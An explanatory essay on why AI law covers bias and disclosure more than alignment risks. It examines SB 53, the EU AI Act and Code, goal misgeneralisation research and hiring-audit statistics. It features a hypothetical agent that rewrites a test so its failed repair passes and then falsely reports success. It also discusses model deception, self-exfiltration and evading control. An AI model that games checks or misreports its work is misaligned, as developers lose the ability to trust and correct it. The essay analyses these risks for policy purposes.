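# Why AI regulation reaches bias and transparency more readily than deceptive behaviour and other alignment risks

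## Two kinds of AI risk and what an enforceable rule needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and official standards that governments apply to the people who build, sell and use AI systems. Much of it concerns discrimination and disclosure. For example, an employer may have to check that a screening program treats men and women alike, and a company may have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Fewer rules address systems that deceive their developers, pursue aims nobody gave them or slip out of human control, and those rules tend to be less detailed. The difference is one of degree, and it has narrowed since 2025 as laws aimed at the most capable models have come into force.

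### Two examples

Suppose a company uses a program to rank job applicants. The developer trained it on the company's records from ten years when it hired mostly men. The program now shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply and 15 of every 100 women. This is a deployment harm, meaning harm to people from an AI system in use. The women left off the shortlist can be identified and have a grievance, and the employer already keeps the evidence in its files. Anyone who can count the applicants by sex can find the difference in rates without examining how the program works.

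Suppose a software firm asks an AI agent to fix a fault in its payment system. An agent is a model that can edit files and run programs without a person approving each step. The agent's repair does not work, but it rewrites the automatic test to pass whatever the code does and tells the firm's developer that the job is finished. This is an example of alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, including when nobody is watching. Customers may not have lost any money yet, but the report that the firm's developer would normally consult is false. The episode may also matter less for the payment system than for what it suggests about the same model on other jobs. The most extreme case is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system.

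The two kinds of risk overlap. The hiring tool also learned something that its developer did not want, and a deceptive agent can hurt customers once a firm deploys it. The practical difference for a lawmaker is that the evidence about the hiring tool comes from outcomes that have already happened to people, while much of the evidence about the agent depends on how the model would behave in circumstances that nobody has yet observed.

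### Training, testing and release

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts, so engineers do not write the model line by line. Training a language model usually starts with pretraining, in which the program adjusts the weights step by step to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Later stages shape how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks and receives a numerical score, called a reward, and the program shifts it towards behaviour that scored well. The developer chooses the data and the reward, but any aim the finished model acts on is a by-product of these, and the developer has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

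Developers test the model during training and again afterwards. They give it sets of questions and simulated tasks and try to provoke bad behaviour, and sometimes outside evaluators do the same. Many developers then use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, before they sell access to it or publish the weights. After release, they monitor how people use it and issue new versions. A legal duty could apply at any of these stages, but the job applicant in the first example is affected only after release.

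### Goal misgeneralisation and the CoinRun agent

A model can learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it in new situations. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and the standard illustration is *CoinRun*, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and is rewarded only for collecting a single coin at the far right.

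In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agents could still reach, the agents still avoided the hazards skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "move right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, and "move right" was apparently easier to learn. Even "move right" is an inference, because an agent heading for the wall would have looked the same. Further experiments favoured "move right".

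The paper also defines goal misgeneralisation formally. Let τ be the agent's trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions it passes through. Then p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if it came from a mechanism with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ). In other words, the agent is competent at the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a small grid world, but they describe one natural way of setting up p_agt as intractable in practice, and nobody can simply apply the definition to a large commercial model.

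A success rate alone can make the problem look like partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59% of the levels where the coin had been moved. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because a character running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

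The problem in the game was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Both fixes, however, required researchers to know already which feature of the game to vary. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal, and a developer who had not thought to test which one the agent had learned would have found out only afterwards.

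These toy settings prove that the failure is possible, but they don't measure how common it is in commercial systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists goal misgeneralisation among seven warning signs of loss of control, and reports that all seven have appeared across experiments, academic research and products in use.

### Deceptive behaviour and capability control

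Deceptive behaviour here means that a model causes its developer, evaluator or user to believe something false in a way that serves an outcome they did not ask for. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects, which avoids the objection that deceiving requires an intention and nobody knows whether a model has any. Under this definition, a model deceives when it sends a signal, a person forms a belief from it and acts reasonably on that belief, and the action brings the model some actual or potential benefit. In the example of the failed repair, the signal is the report, the belief is that the fault has gone, and the benefit might be the reward that training attached to finished jobs. The definition excludes hallucination, in which a model produces unfounded content without gaining anything from the reader's response.

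It still depends partly on the model's inner state. One of its conditions is that the person's belief differs from what the model itself takes to be true, so an investigator has to establish what the agent "knew" when it wrote its report. Statutory wording raises the same difficulty.

Chen and colleagues trace deception to three factors: an incentive left by training (goal misgeneralisation is one source), enough capability to plan and carry it out, and a trigger such as weak supervision. The second factor suggests a different kind of remedy, capability control, which limits what a model can do, for example by restricting its training data, computing power or tools. The survey recommends giving a model only the tools it needs and adding checks before high-risk actions. If the agent in the example had lacked permission to edit the test file, it could not have faked the result that way, whatever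 its aims. A regulator can inspect permissions far more easily than aims. However, this restriction also makes the agent less useful, since it cannot repair a faulty test.

### What an enforceable rule needs

A statute could require in one sentence that AI systems be fair, or that they not deceive their developers. Neither requirement would bind anyone in practice until someone settled seven further matters.

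An enforceable rule must define the harm precisely enough for a court to decide whether a given case falls within the definition. It needs a test that yields a result and a threshold beyond which that result counts as a breach. It must state when the duty begins, whether at training, internal use, sale or use on the public. It must also prescribe a design, set a result to reach, or require a process such as a written risk assessment. The rule needs a legal basis, since an agency can order only what a legislature has authorised and a constitution allows. To check compliance, officials or auditors in practice need access to records or systems and staff who understand them. Finally, the rule needs enough political support to pass and then to stay in force despite opposition from the people it burdens.

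Most of what an enforceable rule needs already exists for the hiring tool. American law has long recognised disparate impact, which means a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent. The test compares the selection rates of two groups. The duty begins when the employer uses the tool on applicants. Employment law already covers the employer, and the applicant files are available to inspect. Voters also know what it is like to be turned down for a job.

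In the agent's case, even the harm is hard to define. It could be the altered test, the false report, or the model's tendency to produce both again. Each definition would need a different compliance check, and there is no agreed threshold for the tendency. A duty that began only at public release would not cover an agent that its developer uses only internally. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will be honest, so they could not be sure of meeting a rule that required honesty. If the rule required only a risk assessment, a developer could comply by writing a careful assessment of a model that was still deceptive.

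The requirements also depend on one another, so one missing requirement can make the rest ineffective. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe documents that instruct officials to draw up a plan for monitoring security weaknesses in AI systems but give no criteria for assessing them. They argue that the people responsible may then struggle to work out what compliance means, or may pass the responsibility to one another.

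### How large the gap in coverage is

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tried to count how often governments deal with each AI risk. They used AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that directly address AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reports the pilot, which used a language model to sort more than 950 of these documents by the risks they cover because there were too many to read closely. According to CSET, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran it on the whole set. In April 2026, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update that covers more than 1,000 documents.

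The model scored each document on each of 24 risks. A score of 1 means the risk does not appear, and 2 means a brief mention with no specific measures. A score of 3, "good coverage", requires governance measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's results, the most covered risks are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. AI welfare and rights is the least covered, below multi-agent risks (from AI systems interacting with one another), the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

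That ranking only partly supports the contrast between bias and alignment. Discrimination is not among the five most covered risks, and misaligned goals are not among the five least covered. Most of the least covered subjects are social or economic, and AI welfare concerns harm to AI systems rather than harm from them. Only multi-agent risks, which include collusion between systems, are closely related to alignment.

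Hung and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They counted mentions and good coverage of every risk in the archive's 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22.0% |
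| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26.1% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 72 | 44.2% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 32.5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5.3% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | none |

Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals, a category that includes goal misgeneralisation and deception. Discrimination gets good coverage in nearly four times as many documents as misaligned goals, and transparency in about seven times as many. The gap is wider in the number of documents than in depth of coverage. If the classifier had rated coverage as good in six more of the 38 documents on misaligned goals, the topic would have matched discrimination in depth.

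In this scheme, "transparency" refers to the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its decisions. This is broader than labelling chatbots, and progress on it would also help with alignment. "Dangerous capabilities", which appears in more documents than discrimination does, covers weapons development, cyberattacks, deception and self-proliferation, whether caused by a malicious person or a misaligned system. Federal documents therefore do address the risks of very capable models, but they deal with a model's capabilities much more often than its goals.

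The weaknesses in these counts could skew the comparison in different directions. AGORA leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without naming it. A civil rights statute that already covers the hiring tool therefore adds nothing to the figure for discrimination, so the gap in enforceable law is probably larger than the gap in the table. However, Hung and colleagues did not examine state law, and their figures count a major executive order the same as a minor bill. The full archive is also mostly American and mostly federal. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its classifier tends to find coverage wherever governance language is present. An earlier version of its map carried a note that the high rank of "governance failure" was unusable because the model had badly misapplied the term. A systematic validation study was still under way when the group published its current map.

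Many of the documents also never became law. Of those that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's classifier marked as binding law in type, only 43% are enacted and 46% are defunct. Even enacted laws may require little of AI systems. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025), an analysis for CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory, examined 147 AI-related laws that Congress passed between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them parts of annual defence acts. It found that most of these laws commission studies, fund research or convene meetings, and that very few set performance requirements for AI systems. On that evidence, Congress had placed few concrete demands on AI of any kind, and bias rules look strong mainly because older law supports them.

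In a smaller exercise for the essay *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a single author scored 21 prominent instruments from 0 to 3 on 29 risks. Alignment and control scored highest of eight categories, at 1.04, while human and societal risks averaged 0.35. The author chose the instruments partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI and included AI companies' voluntary safety policies, which may help explain why these results reverse the earlier contrast. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the European Union's AI Act. Monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, scored close to zero across all 21 instruments. Provisions backed by enforcement made up 2% of the scores at category level, nearly all from two EU laws. Companies have written a good deal about alignment, but a public authority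 can enforce little of it.

Hung and colleagues suggest that coverage follows existing legal categories. Privacy and system security fit such categories and get attention, while harms that are complex or indirect, or for which nobody is clearly responsible, get less. Their figures support this for the number of documents that mention a risk, but not for the depth of coverage. Privacy and security receive good coverage in about a quarter of the documents that mention them, roughly the same share as misaligned goals. Difficulty of measurement cannot be the whole explanation either. A data centre's electricity use is easy to meter, yet only two of the 38 documents that mention AI's environmental harm set out in detail what to do about it.

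## Defining the harm in law

When employers began using software to choose staff, American law already had a definition of discrimination that applied to this practice. No equivalent existed for a model that misleads the company that built it. The closest definitions date from 2024 and 2025, and their drafters had little case law to draw on.

### Disparate impact

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school diploma and passing test scores from workers who wanted its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work. A lower court had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not object to examining the employer's intent, but held that good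 intent does not redeem tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups (*Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, Teaching American History).

The case concerned Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination in employment. Coffield Law's *Griggs v. Duke Power* quotes the Court's view that Congress had aimed the statute at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer can still defend a practice that has unequal effects by showing that it relates to job performance, according to the headnotes in NAACP LDF's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co. Decision*. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it. In *Albemarle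 Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), which vLex reproduces, the Court added that an employer's lack of bad faith is not a sufficient reason to deny workers back pay. Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

This suits the hiring tool from the earlier example. A rejected woman points to the program and the two shortlisting rates, and the employer then has to show that the program's rankings relate to the job. Neither side has to establish whether the program has anything like a motive. The law sets no minimum number of victims, although officials use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to judge whether a gap in rates is large enough to matter.

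The Trump administration is trying to put intent back into the doctrine. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact rules of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. Unequal effects would lead to liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination, according to the passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order had already told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Ogletree records that several federal departments have since removed disparate impact from their rules under Title VI, the part of the Act that covers recipients of federal money.

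The statute has not changed. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. The EEOC's guidance on AI hiring tools is no longer on its website, but Title VII still applies to those tools, according to the National Law Review. If courts adopted the department's view, however, the women in the example could lose, because an employer that bought a ready-made program may never have wanted to exclude them. Bias law would then also face the problem of proving intent, though in a milder form, because the intent would be that of managers, who write emails and can testify.

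### Disclosure duties

A disclosure rule does not need to define harm, because compliance depends only on whether the company told people what the law requires. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists duties of this kind for chatbots and deepfakes among the transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act. The Act's definition of a deepfake, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, depends on whether the content would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", regardless of the maker's purpose or whether anybody believed it.

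California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, contains a similarly plain duty. A company that releases a new frontier model must publish the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few other facts (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An official could use a checklist to find a missing item in minutes.

Disclosure rules are harder to apply when the fact to be disclosed is uncertain. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To win a case under this provision, the state would have to prove how dangerous the model was, and it might have to address what the company's staff believed at the time.

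### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53 applies to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data, that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with such a model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

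- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition determines what developers must assess and disclose, but causing such a risk is not itself an offence. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, in a civil court. If a case depended on the definition, the Attorney General would have to prove that the risk was foreseeable, that the model's contribution would be material, and that the expected harm passed one of the two thresholds.

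The comparison with human crimes adds a further difficulty because murder generally requires malice and theft by false pretences requires an intent to defraud. SB 53 does not specify whether a court should treat the model's outward acts as enough or look for some machine equivalent of malice. Evading control sounds more like a test of behaviour, but the law does not define "control" either. Pistillo (2025) notes that SB 53, a bill in Congress and the EU's Code of Practice all address loss of control. Apollo Research, the safety group that published this work, argues that policymakers still lack a shared understanding of what the phrase means.

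The thresholds exclude a lot of serious harm. An accident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both. A model that stole small sums from a million people might pass the financial threshold only if a court treated the thefts as one incident. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage. By contrast, a single rejected job applicant can bring a claim under Title VII.

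### Critical safety incidents and the deception clause

SB 53's second important term is "critical safety incident", an event that a frontier developer must report to the state. The term covers four kinds of event: unauthorised access to, or alteration or removal of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; and certain deceptive behaviour by a model.

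Legislators added the requirement of injury late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among the changes made to answer opponents, and describes it as limiting some categories to events "that actually result in harm". If engineers lost control of a model for a week and then recovered it with nobody hurt, the loss of control alone would not be reportable. The law's whistleblower provisions use a slightly broader definition, which also covers a theft of weights that damages only property, but this definition helps decide which employees are protected and does not extend the duty to report.

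Only the deception clause requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is a considerable advance for a lawmaker worried about alignment, because the clause names the behaviour itself and can apply before a disaster.

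A prosecutor would still have trouble with each part of the clause. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", and "to subvert" could refer to the model's purpose or merely to the effect of its actions. The clause does not cover a lie told only to a customer, because the deception must be against the developer. The exception for evaluations is sensible, because without it a company would have to report its own successful safety tests, but it also excludes much of the evidence researchers have about deception. The clause would probably still cover a model caught cheating in a test of some other skill.

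The last condition is likely to be the hardest to prove. It refers to the definition of catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General would have to connect one deceptive act to a higher chance of a disaster above the thresholds. The clause sets no baseline for measuring the increase. A company could argue that it already knew about the model's tendency to deceive, so the latest episode added nothing to the risk. The state could reply that an episode may "demonstrate" an increase that happened earlier, perhaps during training. No penalty applies if the developer and its affiliates have combined annual revenue of $500 million or less, even though smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

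These details also matter outside California. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

For the most capable models, the AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no threshold of deaths or damage. Under Article 3, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

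That definition does not include alignment. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in a long list that also includes harmful bias and discrimination.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has more detailed wording. It is a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

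This document gives alignment a firmer place than bias. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, early drafts also named infringement of fundamental rights as a systemic risk, but the final version does not. It mentions discriminatory bias only as one of many model tendencies that might contribute to a risk, and non-discrimination only as an example for signatories to draw on. Part of the reason may be that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination is hard to fit into that definition because a crude hiring program can discriminate as badly as an advanced one.

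The same condition could exclude some alignment failures. If older and weaker models also faked their results, a company might argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The experts who chaired the drafting favour a narrow reading. In their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they assume that only about 5 to 15 companies will have systemic-risk duties, and they ask the Commission to confirm that those duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

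The Code makes the Commission's task easier when a company has signed it. The signatory has agreed to treat loss of control as a systemic risk, so the Commission need not prove this from first principles. It would have to show that the company failed to identify, analyse or reduce the risk properly. If a company has not signed, the Commission might have to argue each part of the Act's definition of systemic risk.

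### An agent that conceals a failed task

The earlier example shows how these definitions work in practice. An agent failed to repair a payment system, then rewrote the test and reported success. Suppose the underlying model is large enough to fall under both laws, and a programmer notices the false report before any customer loses money.

This is almost certainly not a critical safety incident under SB 53. Nobody has died or been injured, and the agent deceived the model developer's customer, not the developer. The test it rewrote was also the customer's safeguard.

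If the model's developer had been using the agent internally, on its own software, the agent would have deceived the developer outside any evaluation. The company's lawyers could still argue that a software test checks the code and is not one of the "controls or monitoring" the law covers. Even if they lost that argument, a faked repair to a payment system falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The case for applying the law would be much stronger if the agent had switched off the log of its actions while it had access to the model's weights.

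Under the AI Act, the concealed failure is not a "serious incident" either. That term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last category has no minimum severity and would include a breach of the EU's equal-treatment rules, so an unfair shortlist can qualify without causing physical or financial damage. A false report by an agent qualifies only if it leads to one of these outcomes.

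The Code uses the term "near miss" for an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. The failed repair might be one if the fault could have caused serious losses. But the Code calls for data on near misses as part of the report on a serious incident, and does not require a separate report for a near miss.

However, the Code can cover the agent's tendency to repeat the behaviour. If the model regularly hides failures, its developer should consider this when assessing the risk of losing control of it. This duty applies before anyone is hurt. The developer, which wants to sell the model, also makes the first judgement about how serious the tendency is.

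### Whether deception requires intent

In ordinary language and in most fraud law, deceiving someone means misleading them on purpose. Some AI researchers also require intent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) defines dishonesty as statements that contradict the model's own internal beliefs, made with an "explicit or implicit" intent that a human accept them as true. Such a definition has the advantage of separating lies from mistakes, and it can apply to the first lie.

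It is hard to prove that a model intended to deceive. Some researchers treat the reasoning a model writes out before it answers as evidence of what it believes and intends, but the *AI Deception* survey considers it uncertain whether such text amounts to real intention. Companies have no minds either, and courts have long attributed to them the knowledge and intent of their staff. That approach does not work for SB 53's deception clause, because the developer's staff are the people deceived.

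The alternative is to define deception by behaviour. The Code's glossary mostly does this, describing it as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". But the glossary also includes behaviour aimed at evading oversight, such as deliberately underperforming in a test, and that part of the definition again depends on the model's goals.

The main phrase does not distinguish deception from ordinary error. If a model always gives the wrong year for a treaty because its training data contained a misprint, it systematically produces false beliefs, and so on a literal reading it deceives. The drafters cannot have meant this, because elsewhere in the Code they list a tendency to "hallucinate" separately from a tendency to deceive.

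The survey proposes three observable signs that a model's false statements are deceptive: they become more likely when they benefit the model, they recur in similar situations, and they change what people believe and do in a way that produces the benefit. The misprinted year lacks the first sign, since the model gains nothing from it. Invented references that happen to please a reader are also just errors, unless the model produces them consistently and in a way that depends on the reward.

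Suppose an auditor gives the agent 200 repairs that cannot succeed, and tells it which half someone will check by rerunning the tests. An agent that misreads test results should report false successes at about the same rate in both halves, perhaps 10 times in each. If it reports 2 in the half it expects to be checked and 30 in the other, error is a poor explanation. The auditor can reach this conclusion without deciding whether the agent has intentions.

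This is a better definition than the Code's, but it would be awkward in a statute. It depends on a pattern, so it cannot identify a first offence. It also requires some account of what benefits a model, and the reward used in training is only a rough guide to that. The survey acknowledges that a chatbot with no regard for the truth could meet its criteria if its false but engaging answers led people to use it more, so the rule might cover many ordinary products. A lie that nobody believes would fall outside the definition, which requires a change in belief. SB 53's wording, which concerns the use of deceptive techniques, is better suited to failed attempts.

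In *Griggs*, the law aimed to prevent the unequal effect itself, so its cause could be left aside. A model can create the same false belief by mistake or as a strategy, but the two call for different remedies, and only a strategy suggests that the model will resist correction. A legal test for deception therefore needs evidence of how the behaviour varies as well as evidence of its effects.

Legislators can avoid some of this by naming particular acts. The Code counts "self-exfiltration", in which a model accesses or transfers its own weights out of secure storage, as a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must report it whether or not anyone can prove a motive or an injury. SB 53, by contrast, counts the removal of weights as an incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A law could extend the Code's approach to models that disable logs or rewrite tests.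 Such a list would cover only the methods its drafters had thought of, and would miss an agent that hid a failure by leaving it out of its report.

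## Measuring bias and measuring deception

Even after a law defines a harm, someone has to find out whether a particular system causes it. An auditor can measure a hiring tool's effect on women from the employer's files. Nobody keeps equivalent records of when a model deceives people, so researchers have to invent situations that might lead it to deceive, run them many times, and argue about whether the results apply to ordinary use.

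### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the calculation. The auditor first finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and then divides each rate by the highest rate to get the group's impact ratio.

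For example, suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.70 |

The city's rule does not specify whether a ratio of 0.70 is acceptable. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines (EEOC, 2024), officials generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, and the tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.80. The tool in the first example, which shortlisted 30% of men and 15% of women, has a ratio of 0.50.

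The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes the 80% figure as a rule of thumb that is "not intended as a legal definition", and a low ratio justifies only an initial inference. New York City's Local Law 144 makes the measurement compulsory but sets no pass mark. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

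The auditor's results also depend on which groups the law requires auditors to compare. The city requires separate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The EEOC does not require employers to compare combinations, on the grounds that a neutral procedure with no effect on either sex or any race is unlikely to affect a subgroup. But comparing combinations can show a larger disparity than comparing by sex or race alone. If a tool considers 100 people from each of four groups and selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women, the ratio is 0.91 by both sex and race, but only 0.67 for Black women.

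Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. In one example in the city's rule, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median for "culture fit", which gives women a ratio of 0.82. This method can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, nearly all the interviewees could be men even though equal shares of men and women scored above the median.

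Audits also leave out applicants who did not state their sex or race, because the city does not let auditors guess. In another example in the rule, the tool assessed 250 such people alongside 2,571 whose details were known. If the tool treated those 250 differently, the published ratios would not show it.

### Small and large samples

A ratio can fall below 0.80 by chance. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and a fair tool gives each applicant a 50% chance of selection. If it selects six men and four women, the ratio is 0.67. The tool would select at least two more men than women about a quarter of the time. With 100 applicants of each sex, it would select at least 18 more men than women, such as 60 men and 42 women, less than 1% of the time.

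An example in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule shows the same problem. A tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%), compared with 52.2% of white men, for a ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the auditor must explain the omission and publish the group's numbers. This avoids reading too much into a single decision, but it also gives the smallest groups the least protection.

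Federal officials use judgement when the numbers are small. The EEOC gives the example of an employer who hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The Black hiring rate is 0.75 times the white rate, but it would have been the higher of the two if the employer had given one of those jobs to a Black applicant instead of a white one. Officials would not assume adverse impact from these figures alone, but they would if the lower rate continued for long enough to form a pattern. An employer produces this extra evidence by continuing to hire.

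In large samples the four-fifths rule can be too lenient. The EEOC gives the example of a policy of rejecting anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and officials would treat this as adverse impact because the figures are reliable and the difference matters in practice. Courts also use tests of statistical significance, which can contradict the four-fifths rule. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculated both kinds of error and concluded that the rule would miss many real cases of discrimination and often condemn fair practices.

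The federal benchmark may also disappear. The Office of Legal Counsel's (2026) opinion against the EEOC's rules also covers the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. Rescission would remove an official view of which ratios are suspicious, but anyone could still calculate them, and New York City's own rule contains the formula.

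### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

A more fundamental objection is that the impact ratio measures only one idea of fairness, and other reasonable ideas contradict it. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Some courts consult such scores when deciding bail, parole or sentences.

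ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, compared defendants' COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes the company as saying that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race".

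Both descriptions of the data were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could hardly have come out otherwise. The argument uses four quantities for each group:

- p is the share of the group that reoffends
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who reoffend
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rated low risk
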